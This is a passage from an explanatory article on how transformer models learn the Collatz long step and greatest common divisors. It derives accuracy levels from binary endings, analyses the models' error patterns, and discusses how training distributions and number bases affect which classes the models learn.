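The block's bits come from starting with 3^*k* − 1 and halving repeatedly, adding 3^*k* first whenever the number is odd, until the sequence repeats. Each even number gives a 0 and each odd number a 1, written from right to left. For *k* = 2, the sequence is 8, 4, 2, 1, 5, 7 and then 8 again, so the block is 111000. The block is 10 for *k* = 1 and already 18 bits long for *k* = 3.

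For example, 67 is 1000011 in binary and ends in two ones, so *k* = 2. The special sequence ends in …11100011. The last five bits of 67 match it and the sixth does not, so *k*′ = 5 − 2 = 3. Direct calculation gives the same result. 67 goes to 101 and then 152, which is halved three times, to 76, 38 and 19. The special sequence is the ending a number would need for the halvings to go on forever, and they stop where the input first differs from it.

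The input must match the special sequence on *k* + *k*′ bits and differ from it on the next bit, so its last *k* + *k*′ + 1 bits determine both loop lengths.

An older result about parities, meaning whether each number in a sequence is odd or even, gives the same number of bits with a shorter argument. Rozier (2018), in *Parity sequences of the 3x+1 map on the 2-adic integers*, states that two integers have the same first *j* parities exactly when they have the same remainder on division by 2^*j*. Rozier credits Everett and Terras with independently introducing these lists of parities. *Stochastic Models for the 3x+1 and 5x+1 Problems* (2009) gives half of the result as a theorem, that the first *k* parities repeat with period 2^*k* as the starting number increases.

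This follows from how the difference between two sequences changes. Two numbers have the same parity exactly when their difference is even. As long as the current numbers in the two sequences have the same parity, both undergo the same operation. A halving divides their difference by 2 and an up-step multiplies it by 3/2, so either way the difference loses exactly one factor of 2. The parities therefore agree for as many terms as the starting difference has factors of 2. So the first *j* parities agree exactly when the starting numbers differ by a multiple of 2^*j*.

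A long Collatz step passes through *k* odd numbers, then *k*′ even numbers, and ends at an odd number. For example, the step from 27 consists of 27, 41, 62 and 31, which are odd, odd, even and odd. All inputs with the same loop lengths share their first *k* + *k*′ + 1 parities, and no other inputs do. By the older result, these inputs also share their last *k* + *k*′ + 1 bits, so each pair of loop lengths has exactly one binary ending. Charton and Narayanan's theorem adds a way to write down that ending. Charton notes that the theorem is related to a 2006 theorem by Kontorovich and Sinai.

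### From endings to accuracy levels

The frequency of a class follows from the length of its ending. An ending of *k* + *k*′ + 1 bits must have 1 as its last bit, because the inputs are odd. The other *k* + *k*′ bits can each be 0 or 1, which allows 2^(*k* + *k*′) endings, all equally common among random odd numbers. Only one of them belongs to a given pair of loop lengths, so

$$P(k, k') = \frac{1}{2^{k + k'}}$$

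Half of all odd inputs have *k* = 1, a quarter have *k* = 2, and so on. The same proportions hold for *k*′ whatever the value of *k*, so the two loop lengths behave like independent counts of the coin tosses needed to get a first head.

Each accuracy level is the sum of the frequencies of the classes learned so far. The class with *k* = *k*′ = 1 has frequency 1/4, so the first level is 25 percent. Adding the pair (2, 1), with frequency 1/8, gives 37.5 percent. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 1) add 1/8 and 1/16, bringing the total to 56.25 percent.

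The table continues this calculation and compares it with the final scores of the odd-base models:

| Level *p* | Pairs (*k*, *k*′) added | Expected accuracy (percent) | Odd bases that ended near this level | Their accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 25 | 3 | 24.8 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 37.5 | 11 | 37.3 |
| 3 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | 56.25 | 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 53, 55 | 55.4 to 56.9 |
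| 4 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 71.875 | 7, 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 39, 41, 47, 49, 51 | 70.2 to 71.7 |
| 5 | (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (5, 1) | 82.8 | 9, 15, 17, 45 | 81.9 to 82.6 |
| 6 | (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2), (6, 1) | 89.8 | 33 | 88.6 |

Most of the scores are slightly below the expected values, as they should be if models still make a few mistakes in the classes they have learned.

A single formula gives all these levels. It does not come from Charton and Narayanan's paper but from adding up the classes they list. At level *p*, a model has learned every pair whose sum *k* + *k*′ is at most *p*, together with the pair (*p*, 1). There are *s* − 1 pairs with the sum *s*, each with a frequency of 1/2^*s*. The expected accuracy is therefore

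$$A_p = \sum_{s=2}^{p} \frac{s-1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{2^{p+1}} = 1 - \frac{2p+1}{2^{p+1}}$$

For *p* = 3, the sum is 1/4 + 2/8 + 1/16, or 9/16, which is 56.25 percent.

Charton and Narayanan also checked directly which pairs a model had learned. At level 4, the base 27 model got right up to three halvings after one up-step, up to two halvings after two up-steps, and one halving after three or four up-steps. These are exactly the seven pairs in the first four rows of the table. At level 5, the base 9 model had learned exactly the eleven pairs in the first five rows.

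The researchers say that models learn classes of inputs in order of increasing *k* + *k*′, but this is only approximately true. Models learn the pair (3, 1), whose sum is 4, together with (1, 2), whose sum is 3. Frequency does not fully explain the order either. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally common, but models learn (2, 1) one level earlier. Many examples of a class don't guarantee that a model will learn it. The base 3 model trained on about 37 million inputs that end in 1011 and still failed on them.

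Two odd bases are missing from the table because their models ended between levels. Base 43 scored 59.4 percent and base 57 scored 65.3 percent. A model at level 3 that also learns (4, 1), but neither of the other two level 4 pairs, has an expected accuracy of 59.4 percent. Learning one of those pairs as well raises it to 65.6 percent. So both models may have stopped partway through learning a group of classes. Charton and Narayanan saw intermediate steps of this kind in some learning curves, but we can't rule out from the final scores alone that the models had partly learned several classes. Charton also lists a level of 50 percent, which a model would reach by learning 1101 before 00111, though none of the odd-base models ended there.

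Models trained on the same base can stop at different levels. Charton and Narayanan give a second set of scores for the same bases, which they use as a baseline for later experiments. In this set, base 7 has 36.9 percent instead of 70.2, base 37 has 37.7 instead of 56.0, and base 15 has 71.2 instead of 82.0. Each of these scores is close to one of the levels in the table, so the levels are more stable than the point where a model stops.

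A simpler version of the task provides an independent check on the calculation. Charton and Narayanan trained models to carry out only the up-steps and output the even number at the end of them, which is 62 for the input 27. Only *k* matters here, so a model that has learned the inputs with up to *j* up-steps should score 1 − 1/2^*j*, or 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent for *j* from 1 to 4. After 400 million examples, the base 13 model scored 50.5 percent, models using eight odd bases scored about 75.5, and models using sixteen scored between 87.5 and 87.8. These scores are close to the levels predicted by applying the same reasoning about frequencies to this task. The result also shows that models can learn in steps when the task has only one loop of varying length.

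For the long step, the gaps between accuracy levels get smaller as accuracy rises. The largest, between levels 2 and 3, is almost 19 percentage points. The gap between levels 9 and 10 is only 0.8 points, so a curve would look nearly smooth there even if it were still rising level by level.

At the top of the range, the formula also stops describing which classes a model has learned. The base 32 model made 265 errors on 100,000 test inputs, so its accuracy was close to that expected at level 12. But it failed on every input with more than nine up-steps, and these inputs account for 212 of the errors. Another 39 errors were on inputs with exactly nine up-steps, and 14 were on inputs with fewer. A model at level 12 would make about 195 errors on that last group, because it would fail whenever a few up-steps came before a long run of halvings, but the base 32 model handled nearly all such runs.

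## What does a model answer on inputs it has not yet learned?

When a transformer fails on a Collatz input, it usually applies the right formula with loop lengths that are too short. It stops halving too early, or it makes too few up-steps before it starts to halve. Charton and Narayanan found this by analysing trained models' errors, and they call the result "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models". The account predicts most of the models' answers, right and wrong. But different calculations can lead to the same answers, so the account may not identify the algorithm the models use.

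### Dividing the answer by the correct one

The researchers divided each trained model's answers on the test inputs by the correct answers. The ratios clustered around a few values, such as 2, 4, 8, 2/3 and 4/9. If the wrong answers were random, the ratios would be spread over a wide range.

The parity of the answers also suggested that the errors were not random. Every correct answer is odd, but the base 27 model gave even answers to 25,082 of the 100,000 inputs, and these made up 88 percent of its errors. If it had guessed the parity, only about half of its errors would have been even.

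### Too few halvings

In odd bases, about 70 percent of errors equal the correct answer times a small power of two. For the input 37, for example, the up-step gives 56, and three halvings then give the correct answer, 7. A model that has learned only *k*′ = 1 halves 56 once and answers 28, a term of the sequence that comes two halvings before 7 and is therefore four times the correct answer.

In general, if a model halves *l* times when the input requires *k*′ halvings, the ratio of its answer to the correct one is

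$$\frac{\text{answer}}{\kappa(n)} = 2^{k'-l}$$

For example, the base 27 model made at most three halvings after one up-step, so when an input needed six, its answer was eight times too large. It made this kind of error on 99 percent of inputs with a familiar number of up-steps but too many halvings.

If this explanation is right, the frequency of these errors should follow from the classes a model has learned. A model at accuracy level *p* can handle up to *p* up-steps, which covers a share 1 − 1/2^*p* of all inputs. It answers some of these correctly and should make power-of-two errors on the rest. Subtracting the expected accuracy gives an expected share of

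$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{p}}\right)-\left(1-\frac{2p+1}{2^{p+1}}\right)=\frac{2p-1}{2^{p+1}}$$

This calculation is not in the paper, but it fits the paper's measurements well:

| Level *p* | Odd bases at this level | Expected power-of-two errors (percent of all answers) | Measured (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 11 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
| 3 | Eight bases | 31.3 | 28.6 to 31.1 |
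| 4 | Eleven bases | 21.9 | 20.4 to 21.6 |
| 5 | 9, 15, 17, 45 | 14.1 | 13.4 to 13.8 |
| 6 | 33 | 8.6 | 8.0 |

The errors also help explain the two odd-base models that ended between levels. Correct answers and power-of-two errors should together make up 93.75 percent of the total if a model can handle up to four up-steps, and 87.5 percent if it can handle up to three. The combined share for the base 57 model is 93.0 percent, so it had probably learned (4, 1). The share for the base 43 model is 87.9 percent, so it probably had not learned (4, 1), although doing so would have explained its accuracy of 59.4 percent. It had more likely learned part of a class with fewer up-steps and more halvings.

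### The same error in even bases

In an even base, the last digit alone shows whether a number is odd, and models learn to end their answers with an odd digit. Most of them therefore give answers that are a small odd number away from twice or four times the correct answer, which would be even. For example, a model that halves only once might answer 27 or 29 on the input 37, rather than 28.

The base 26 model made 10,675 errors. Only 328 were exact power-of-two errors, but another 6,004 were within 0.1 percent of one. In about 80 percent of these near cases, the difference was 1, 13 or 169. Half the base is 13, and 169 is 13 squared. When you halve a base 26 number by hand, each odd digit carries 13 to the digit on its right, so a mistake in a carry could produce a difference of 13. The researchers did not test this explanation.

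In another 2,322 cases, the ratio was close to a power of two divided by 26. In these cases the model ended its answer one digit early, which makes a base-26 number about 26 times smaller. In 215 cases the ratio was a power of two divided by 26². Together, these errors and the near power-of-two errors make up about 80 percent of the model's mistakes.

### Too few up-steps

A different error occurs when an input needs more up-steps than the model has learned. The input 31 needs five up-steps (47, 71, 107, 161 and 242) and then one halving, which gives the correct answer, 121. A model limited to three up-steps stops at 107 and halves it to get 53.5, so it has to output a nearby whole number. Its output is about (2/3)², or 0.44, times the correct answer.

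Each missing up-step reduces the answer by a factor of about 2/3, and each missing halving doubles it. If *k*<sub>max</sub> is the largest number of up-steps the model has learned, and it always halves once on these inputs, then

$$\frac{\text{answer}}{\kappa(n)} \approx \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{k-k_{\max}} 2^{k'-1}$$

The base 26 model had learned inputs that need up to six up-steps. Of the 100,000 test inputs, 1,545 needed more, and the model got all of them wrong. Charton and Narayanan classed 1,473 of these errors as hard, meaning the model's answer was neither a near miss nor close to a power of two times the correct answer. In 82 percent of the hard errors, the model answered as if the input needed six up-steps and one halving. Most of the other hard errors also matched the formula with wrong loop lengths, such as seven up-steps and one halving. The corresponding share was 86 percent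 in base 38, 90 percent in base 19 and 92 percent in base 27.

These errors also explain the remaining even answers in base 27. An answer of 53.5 can become 53 or 54, so about half of the hard errors should be even. Power-of-two errors made up 21.6 percent of all the model's answers, and other errors made up 7.0 percent. Adding half of 7.0 to 21.6 gives 25.1 percent, which matches the 25,082 even answers.

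### Near misses in the best bases

The best models make a different kind of error, in which the answer is usually close to the correct value. In base 24, the model gave 243 wrong answers, and 84 percent of them were within 1 percent of the correct value. The figure for base 32 was 93 percent. On average, the wrong answers had about half their digits right, mostly at the beginning and end. For example, one correct answer in base 24 had the digits 4, 21, 20, 6, 7, 3, 20, 2, 20, 1. The model replaced the 3 and the 20 after it with two 8s and got every other digit right, so its answer was off by about one part in nine million.

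The loop-length rule does not describe these errors. The base 32 model had learned inputs with up to nine up-steps, so the rule predicts that its answer to an input with ten would be about two thirds of the correct value, or a multiple of that. But at least 194 of its 212 answers on inputs with more than nine up-steps were within 1 percent of the correct value. The model must have come close to applying the right loop lengths and then got some of the middle digits wrong. The view that the main difficulty is the loops rather than the arithmetic therefore fits the weaker models much better than the few mistakes of the best ones.

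### Each new bit splits a group

The errors show which inputs a model treats alike. At the first level, it applies one up-step and one halving to every input. It then behaves as if it could read one more binary digit, or bit, at each level. The table gives the loop lengths (*k*, *k*′) it uses for each ending, and the answers this predicts for 37 (100101 in binary) and 31 (11111) before any rounding:

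| Level | Binary ending and loop lengths used | Answer for 37 | Answer for 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: (1, 1) | 28 | 23.5 |
| 2 | 01: (1, 1); 11: (2, 1) | 28 | 35.5 |
| 3 | 001: (1, 1); 101: (1, 2); 011: (2, 1); 111: (3, 1) | 14 | 53.5 |
| 4 | 001: (1, 1); 1101: (1, 2); 0101: (1, 3); 1011: (2, 1); 0011: (2, 2); 0111: (3, 1); 1111: (4, 1) | 7 | 80.5 |

The model begins to answer 37 correctly at level 4 and 31 at level 5. The group of inputs ending in 001 never splits, because all its members need exactly one up-step and one halving.

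The table shows that a model can answer correctly on a class of inputs without recognising that class. A model at level 2, for example, is right on numbers that end in 1011 because it uses the same loop lengths for every number that ends in 11, and these happen to be correct for 1011. This also explains why models learn the pair (2, 1) before (1, 2), although the two are equally common. A model gets (2, 1) right once it uses the second bit from the right to separate 11 from 01, but (1, 2) also requires the third bit, to separate 101 from 001.

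In each group, the model uses the loop lengths that are most common in that group. Among numbers that end in 11, for example, the most common pair is (2, 1). Charton's models for the greatest common divisor similarly gave each group of pairs its most common divisor. So a model may use the longest loop lengths it has learned simply because they are the best single guess for inputs it can't tell apart.

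Charton and Narayanan report that their rules account for more than 99 percent of answers on inputs with up to *k*<sub>max</sub> up-steps, and for 85 to 95 percent on inputs with more. The first figure must include approximate answers in some bases, because in the odd bases that ended at one of the levels, correct answers and exact power-of-two errors cover between 96.6 and 99.5 percent of inputs with up to *k*<sub>max</sub> up-steps. The figure for hard errors in base 26 is 82 percent, slightly below the second range. Even so, the rules predict what the wrong answers will be, which is a much harder test than predicting which inputs a model will get wrong.

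### Do the answers identify the algorithm?

Charton and Narayanan study their models by comparing inputs with answers, without examining the weights. They argue that this approach suits mathematical problems because researchers can use known theory to interpret a pattern and generate as many new examples as they need to test it. In the Collatz problem, they used the ratios of 2 and 2/3 to form a hypothesis about loop lengths, which they could check on individual inputs. The pattern of learned classes also led them to prove a theorem about binary endings. Each experiment took a few hours on one outdated graphics processor.

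The models succeed when three halvings are needed but stop too early when four are. A program that keeps halving until it reaches an odd number would not do this, so the models must be doing something other than running the general Collatz procedure.

But many algorithms remain possible. For a number that ends in 0111, a model could make three up-steps and then halve the result, or it could compute (27*n* + 19)/16 directly. It could also calculate the results for every pair of loop lengths it has learned and select one. All three methods give the same answer. Charton and Narayanan write that models learn each new pair as if they already knew the general formula and only had to find out where to apply it. This is a plausible explanation for the sudden steps, but the answers alone can't confirm it.

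*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies to neural networks the three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is what a system computes, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementation level is how its parts carry out that procedure. The error analysis describes in detail what a network computes and narrows down the procedures it could be following. At the implementation level, a complete record of the network's calculations is always available, but it is usually too long to explain anything.

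Charton also concludes from the errors that a transformer knows more about the problem than its answers show. He compares this to tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but can't put into words. The power-of-two errors are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a model that answers 28 for the input 37 has done part of the calculation correctly but needs no information about how many halvings should follow. Evidence that the model has information about the correct number of halvings would have to come from its internal representations, and Charton lists probing those as an open question.

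### How odd-base models read binary endings

The largest gap in the account is that it doesn't explain how an odd-base model finds the binary ending of its input. A standard method uses a weighted sum of the digits. In base 27, it gives the remainder on division by 8 by multiplying the digits, from last to first, by 1, 3, 1, 3 and so on, adding the results, and taking the remainder of the sum on division by 8. These weights work because 27 leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 8, and 27² leaves 1. But earlier research found that transformers struggle to learn such sums.

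Charton and Narayanan tested whether models might first convert their inputs to binary. They trained models to convert numbers from 14 bases into bases 2, 8, 24 and 32, using 700 million examples for each model. Only eight models reached 98 percent accuracy. Six of them converted from base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, and two converted from base 12 to base 24. No model converting from an odd base reached 0.2 percent.

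The researchers conclude that this refutes their hypothesis. It is good evidence against a complete conversion, but a Collatz model at level 4 needs only the last four bits of a number that can have 40. A model could learn to find those four bits and still fail a test that requires every digit to be right.

The scores for different odd bases give only an unclear hint. The base 33 model was the most accurate of the odd-base models, and in base 33 the sum of the digits is enough to find the last five bits, because 33 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 32. But base 31 needs only a slightly more complicated sum, in which the digits are alternately added and subtracted, and its model ended at 71 percent.

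### What evidence from inside a network adds

In modular multiplication, the task is to multiply two numbers and give the remainder on division by a prime. Every correct method gives the same answers, so a perfect model's outputs cannot show which method it uses. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found from the weights of a trained transformer that it turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. The model represents each number by its exponent and adds the exponents using a few wave-like patterns. The same mechanism appeared with ten different primes, and in about 80 percent of training runs from different random starting weights.

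A formula can also fit a model's answers without describing how the model gets them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number *N* in a base *B*, with a third input, *D*, giving the position of the digit. The correct answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Their models gave the correct answer 99.83 percent of the time. Probes could also read the intermediate results of the formula, such as *N*/*B*^*D*, from the activations at the position of the *D* token. It looked as if the models were calculating the formula step by step.

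To test this, Darade and Thorat replaced what the output positions received from the *D* position with information from another problem. When the other problem had a different *N* or a different *B*, the answer never changed. When it had a different *D*, the model gave the answer for the new *D* in 99.84 percent of cases. So the output positions got *D* from that position but did not use the intermediate results stored there. A wider search found mostly separate routes for *N*, *B* and *D*, which joined only near the output.

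A similar test could show whether a Collatz model stores the number of halvings. If it does, changing the stored value from 2 to 1 should double the answer. Researchers could also look in the encoder for the binary ending, which is the remainder modulo a power of 2. This would be more informative in an odd base than in an even one, where Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that probes could read such remainders just as well from an untrained network.

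Even tests of this kind may not single out one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They compared it with two algorithms by changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and each matched several different parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict or control a model's behaviour. The Collatz rules already predict a model's behaviour on most inputs, but nobody has yet used them to control a model by changing its internal values.

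## What decides which class is learned next?

Transformers usually learn common classes before rare ones, but the order doesn't depend on frequency alone. The way the input is written can make a rare class easier to learn than a common one, and models learn some skills more quickly once they have learned a related one. When researchers made the late classes more common in the training data, the models for the greatest common divisor (GCD) learned many more of them, but the Collatz models in odd bases learned almost nothing.

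Four things could lead a model to learn one class before another: how common the class is, how its inputs are written, how much the model must compute, and what the model has already learned.

### Rarer Collatz classes also need more bits

In the Collatz task, the order of the classes can't show whether frequency or difficulty is responsible. A class with *k* up-steps and *k*′ halvings has the frequency *P* = 1/2^(*k* + *k*′), and its binary ending is *k* + *k*′ + 1 bits long. The number of bits *b* that a model needs to identify the class therefore follows directly from the frequency:

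$$b = 1 + \log_2 \frac{1}{P}$$

A class that is half as common as another takes one more bit to recognise, and it also tends to require more arithmetic. For example, the class ending in 001 requires three bits and a multiplication by 3, while the class ending in 00111, which is a quarter as common, requires five bits and a multiplication by 27.

A model that learned the most common classes first would therefore learn them in nearly the same order as one that learned the easiest first. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the training data, the base or the task.

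### Making large divisors more common

In the ordinary training data for GCDs, the frequency of a GCD of *k* is proportional to 1/*k*², so large GCDs are rare. In one experiment in base 30, Charton drew 5 percent of the training pairs from a distribution in which all GCDs were equally common. The model reached 25 correct GCDs after 30 epochs instead of 250, and 27 after 175 epochs instead of 660.

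This speed-up is larger than the increase in frequency would predict. The last step occurs when the model learns to recognise multiples of 27. If the added GCDs ranged from 1 to 100, as in the balanced test set, each epoch contained about 840 pairs of multiples of 27 instead of 410. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the step would have moved from epoch 660 to about epoch 320, but it moved to epoch 175. This comparison is rough because the timing of a step also varies with the random starting weights.

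The same mixture didn't help in large bases. Charton tried it in 17 bases from 625 to 10,000. The model didn't learn more GCDs than with ordinary data in any of them, and it learned fewer in eleven. In base 1,000, for example, the number fell from 22 to 15.

Charton also tried two larger changes. The first made the frequency of a GCD of *k* proportional to 1/*k*, which lowered the share of pairs with a GCD of 1 from 61 to 19 percent. The second changed the sizes of the numbers but not how often each GCD occurred. In the ordinary data, 90 percent of the numbers are above 100,000, whereas the new data had as many one-digit numbers as six-digit numbers, and both numbers were below 100 in 11 percent of the pairs. Charton calls both distributions log-uniform. The test pairs stayed the same.

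The table gives the number of correct GCDs out of 100:

| Base | Ordinary data | Log-uniform GCDs | Log-uniform numbers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 65 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 64 |
| 211 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 31 | 71 | 91 |
| 2,401 | 14 | 16 | 73 | 89 |

In base 10, making large GCDs more common raised the number of correct GCDs by one, while adding small numbers raised it by 35. Frequency alone can't explain the larger gain, because small numbers have fewer large divisors and so, if anything, make large GCDs somewhat rarer.

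Charton suggests that the models memorise easy examples, such as the GCD of 6 and 9, and that this helps them with harder ones. The mix of easy and hard examples stays constant throughout training, so the models do not forget the easy ones. The order in which the base 10 model learned GCDs also changed. With ordinary data, a base 10 model learns 16 and 25 but never 3, although multiples of 3 are much more common. With this mix, the model knew 1, 2, 4 and 5 after three epochs. It had added 3 and 8 after 25 epochs, 7 and 9 after 220, and 11 after about 750.

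Frequency did matter once the training data contained enough small numbers. With both changes, models in all the bases above 1,000 got between 87 and 91 GCDs right, including all primes up to 53. But the benefit wasn't proportional to the change in frequency. When Charton made the frequency of each GCD *k* proportional to 1/*k*^1.5 in base 1,024, a GCD of 29 became almost four times as common as in the ordinary data, but the number of correct GCDs only rose from 71 to 72. With a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, a GCD of 29 was about nine times as common, and the model got 90 right.

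With both changes, the base 2 model failed to learn a GCD of 1, which is hard to explain by frequency. About 19 percent of its training pairs had a GCD of 1, more than had any other GCD, though Charton attributes the failure to a lack of examples.

Making all GCDs equally common has other effects, which depend on how a model picks an answer for inputs it can't tell apart.

### Making long loops more common

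Charton and Narayanan tried the same approach on the Collatz task, where only about 6 percent of random odd numbers need five or more up-steps. They trained some new models on data in which every number of up-steps from 1 to 16 was equally common, and others on data in which the frequency of *k* up-steps was proportional to 1/*k*. They trained each model on 600 million examples and kept the distribution of halvings and the test set the same.

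| Base | Ordinary data (percent correct) | Frequency of *k* proportional to 1/*k* | All *k* equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 93.9 |
| 22 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| 50 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 49.3 |
| 33 | 89.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 27 | 71.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 0 | 0 |

The base 24 result is evidence that frequency matters. When trained on ordinary data, the base 24 model got every input with more than ten up-steps wrong. Such inputs make up about one in a thousand, or some 300,000 of the 300 million examples in the main experiment. When all values of *k* were equally common, the model trained on about 225 million such inputs and its score rose to 100 percent. So the model could learn long loops but had seen too few of them in the ordinary data.

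The other even bases gave mixed results. When the frequency of *k* was proportional to 1/*k*, for example, base 54 rose from 90.3 to 97.3 percent, while base 10 fell from 93.6 to 90.7. The average score across all 28 even bases was 95 percent with ordinary data, about 95 percent when the frequency of *k* was proportional to 1/*k*, and 91 percent when all values of *k* were equally common.

The odd-base models trained on the two new distributions failed to learn even the first class, inputs ending in 001. These inputs make up a quarter of the test set, so a model that had learned only this class would score 25 percent, but none of these models scored above 1.3 percent. Yet when the frequency of *k* was proportional to 1/*k*, about 15 percent of the training examples, or roughly 89 million, ended in 001. The main experiment had 75 million such examples, and every odd-base model in it learned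 the class.

Whether a model can learn a class must therefore depend on the rest of the training data as well as the number of examples of that class. With a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, 38 percent of the training examples need five or more up-steps. If a model starts by treating every input as if it needed one up-step and one halving, these examples may drown out the ones for which that guess is right. Charton and Narayanan didn't test this explanation. They conclude that odd-base models, at least, seem to need the natural distribution of loop lengths to learn in the usual pattern.

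### How the input is written

The base changes the order in which models learn GCDs, while in the Collatz task it mainly changes how many classes they learn and how quickly.

For GCDs, some of the best evidence comes from base 30. When the frequency of a GCD of *k* was proportional to 1/*k*, Charton's model learned 16, 29 and 31 in addition to its usual GCDs. It didn't learn 7, although 7 was about four times as common as 29 or 31. Charton calls this counter-intuitive, but there are simple tests for divisibility by 29 and 31 because they are one less and one more than the base. A number is divisible by 29 exactly when the sum of its base 30 digits is. It is divisible by 31 exactly when alternately adding and subtracting its digits gives a multiple of 31. For example, 899 is 29 × 31, and its base 30 digits are 29 and 29. Their sum is 58, or 2 × 29, and their difference is 0, a multiple of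 31. A test for 7 would have to multiply the digits by different weights before adding them.

Base 211 fits this explanation too. With ordinary data the model learned only a GCD of 1, but with log-uniform GCDs it also learned 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. Since 210 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, you can test whether a number is divisible by any of these primes by summing its base 211 digits. But the explanation doesn't account for the base 420 model learning 13, for which neither of the two simple tests works.

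In the Collatz task, a model needs the last bits of its input, and even bases differ in how many of these bits each digit gives. If 2^*d* is the largest power of two that divides the base, each digit, counting from the end of the number, gives *d* more bits. To find the last eight bits, a model needs two digits in base 32, three in base 24 and eight in base 26, which is nearly all of the nine digits that a number near a trillion has in that base.

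The final scores of the even-base models largely follow this pattern:

| Even bases | Bits from the last digit | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56 | 3 to 5 | All above 99 |
| 4, 12, 20, 28, 36, 44, 52 | 2 | All above 95 |
| The other fourteen | 1 | About 82 to 99.5 |

Scores vary most in the last group. They were above 99 percent for base 18 but only about 82 percent for base 38, although the last digit gives a single bit in both. Base 2 is also in this group, but its digits are the bits, so a model doesn't have to combine them.

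Changing the base doesn't change the order in which the Collatz classes are learned, probably because they all depend on a number's last bits. The last four bits include the last three, so no base can make a four-bit ending easier to find than the three-bit ending inside it. The base can affect the order for divisors, because it can make one prime easy to recognise and another hard.

Charton and Narayanan's base-conversion experiment shows how much of this information a model does not need. Almost all the models in the experiment failed. Those converting from base 4 to base 24 reached only 47 percent, and none learned to convert from base 56 to base 2 or 8, although in each case one base is a multiple of the other. Yet the base 56 model for the Collatz task scored above 99 percent.

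The choice of base also affects other number-sequence tasks. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next number from a linear congruential generator, given the earlier ones. Such a generator multiplies the current number by *a*, adds *c* and keeps the remainder on division by a modulus *m* to get the next number. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 256 (2⁸), the models needed fewer earlier numbers if the modulus was a power of 2. In base 243 (3⁵), they did better with powers of 3.

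### Smaller tasks are not always easier

If the amount of computation limits a model, a shorter version of the same task should be easier. Charton and Narayanan tested this by removing parts of the long Collatz step.

In the first test, the models computed only the up-steps and output the apex, the number reached before the halvings. Most models did better than on the full task, and scores in even bases ranged from 93.9 to 99.9 percent. In odd bases, the models' accuracy still stopped at separate levels, near 1 − 1/2^*j* for a model that had learned up to *j* up-steps. The test didn't separate frequency from difficulty, because an input with one more up-step is still half as common and takes one more bit to recognise.

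The base 3 model improved from 25 percent on the full task to about 87.5 percent on the apex. A model at this level has to tell apart inputs that end in 01, 011 and 111, whereas on the full task the base 3 model behaved as if it couldn't even separate 01 from 11. So a transformer can learn to find these bits in base 3, but whether it does depends on the rest of the task. The apex models also trained on 400 million examples instead of 300 million, which may have helped. The simpler task didn't help the base 13 model, which fell from 57 to 50.5 percent.

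The second test removed the arithmetic altogether. The models only had to output *k* and *k*′, which are usually small numbers. For the input 37, for example, the answer is 1 and 3. If finding the loop lengths is the difficult part of the full task, as Charton and Narayanan argue, this task should be no harder. But most models did worse:

| Base | Loop lengths only (percent correct) | Full task (percent correct) |
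|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 100 | 98 to 99.7 |
| 24 | 99.98 | 99.7 |
| 12 | 99.1 | 99.5 or more |
| 10 | 81.5 | 95 to 99 |
| 30 | 56.5 | 91 to 95 |
| All odd bases | 25 | 25 to 89 |

The task was easy in bases that are powers of two, where a model can read the loop lengths from the last digits. The model also did slightly better in base 40 than on the full task. In every odd base, it never learned to do more than answer 1 and 1 for every input, which is right for a quarter of them.

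Charton and Narayanan conjecture that the loss is very flat around the simple answer of always predicting 1 and 1. This answer gets at least one of the two numbers right in 75 percent of cases, so small changes to the model's weights may bring almost no improvement. The full task has no such simple answer. The researchers suggest that it might be better to train a model on the full task and calculate the loop lengths from its answers than to train it to predict the lengths directly.

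They did not measure how flat the loss is, but we can calculate how much a model that ignores its input could still gain. It does best by giving each loop length its natural probability, 1/2 for a length of 1, 1/4 for 2, and so on. Its average loss is then 2 ln 2, about 1.39, for each of the two numbers, while a model that reads the bits correctly can bring the loss close to zero. If the conjecture is right, learning is difficult because the first small changes in the right direction bring almost none of this improvement.

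### How long should each class take?

Two theories predict when a network learns each skill. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, from 2023, assumes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they help it. A skill that appears half as often contributes half as much to the gradient, so the network should need twice as long to learn it. If *p* is the frequency of the *n*-th skill, the learning time is

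$$t_n \propto \frac{1}{p_n}$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, proposed a domino model, in which each skill starts to improve when the one before it is complete. Every skill takes the same time, so

$$t_n \propto n$$

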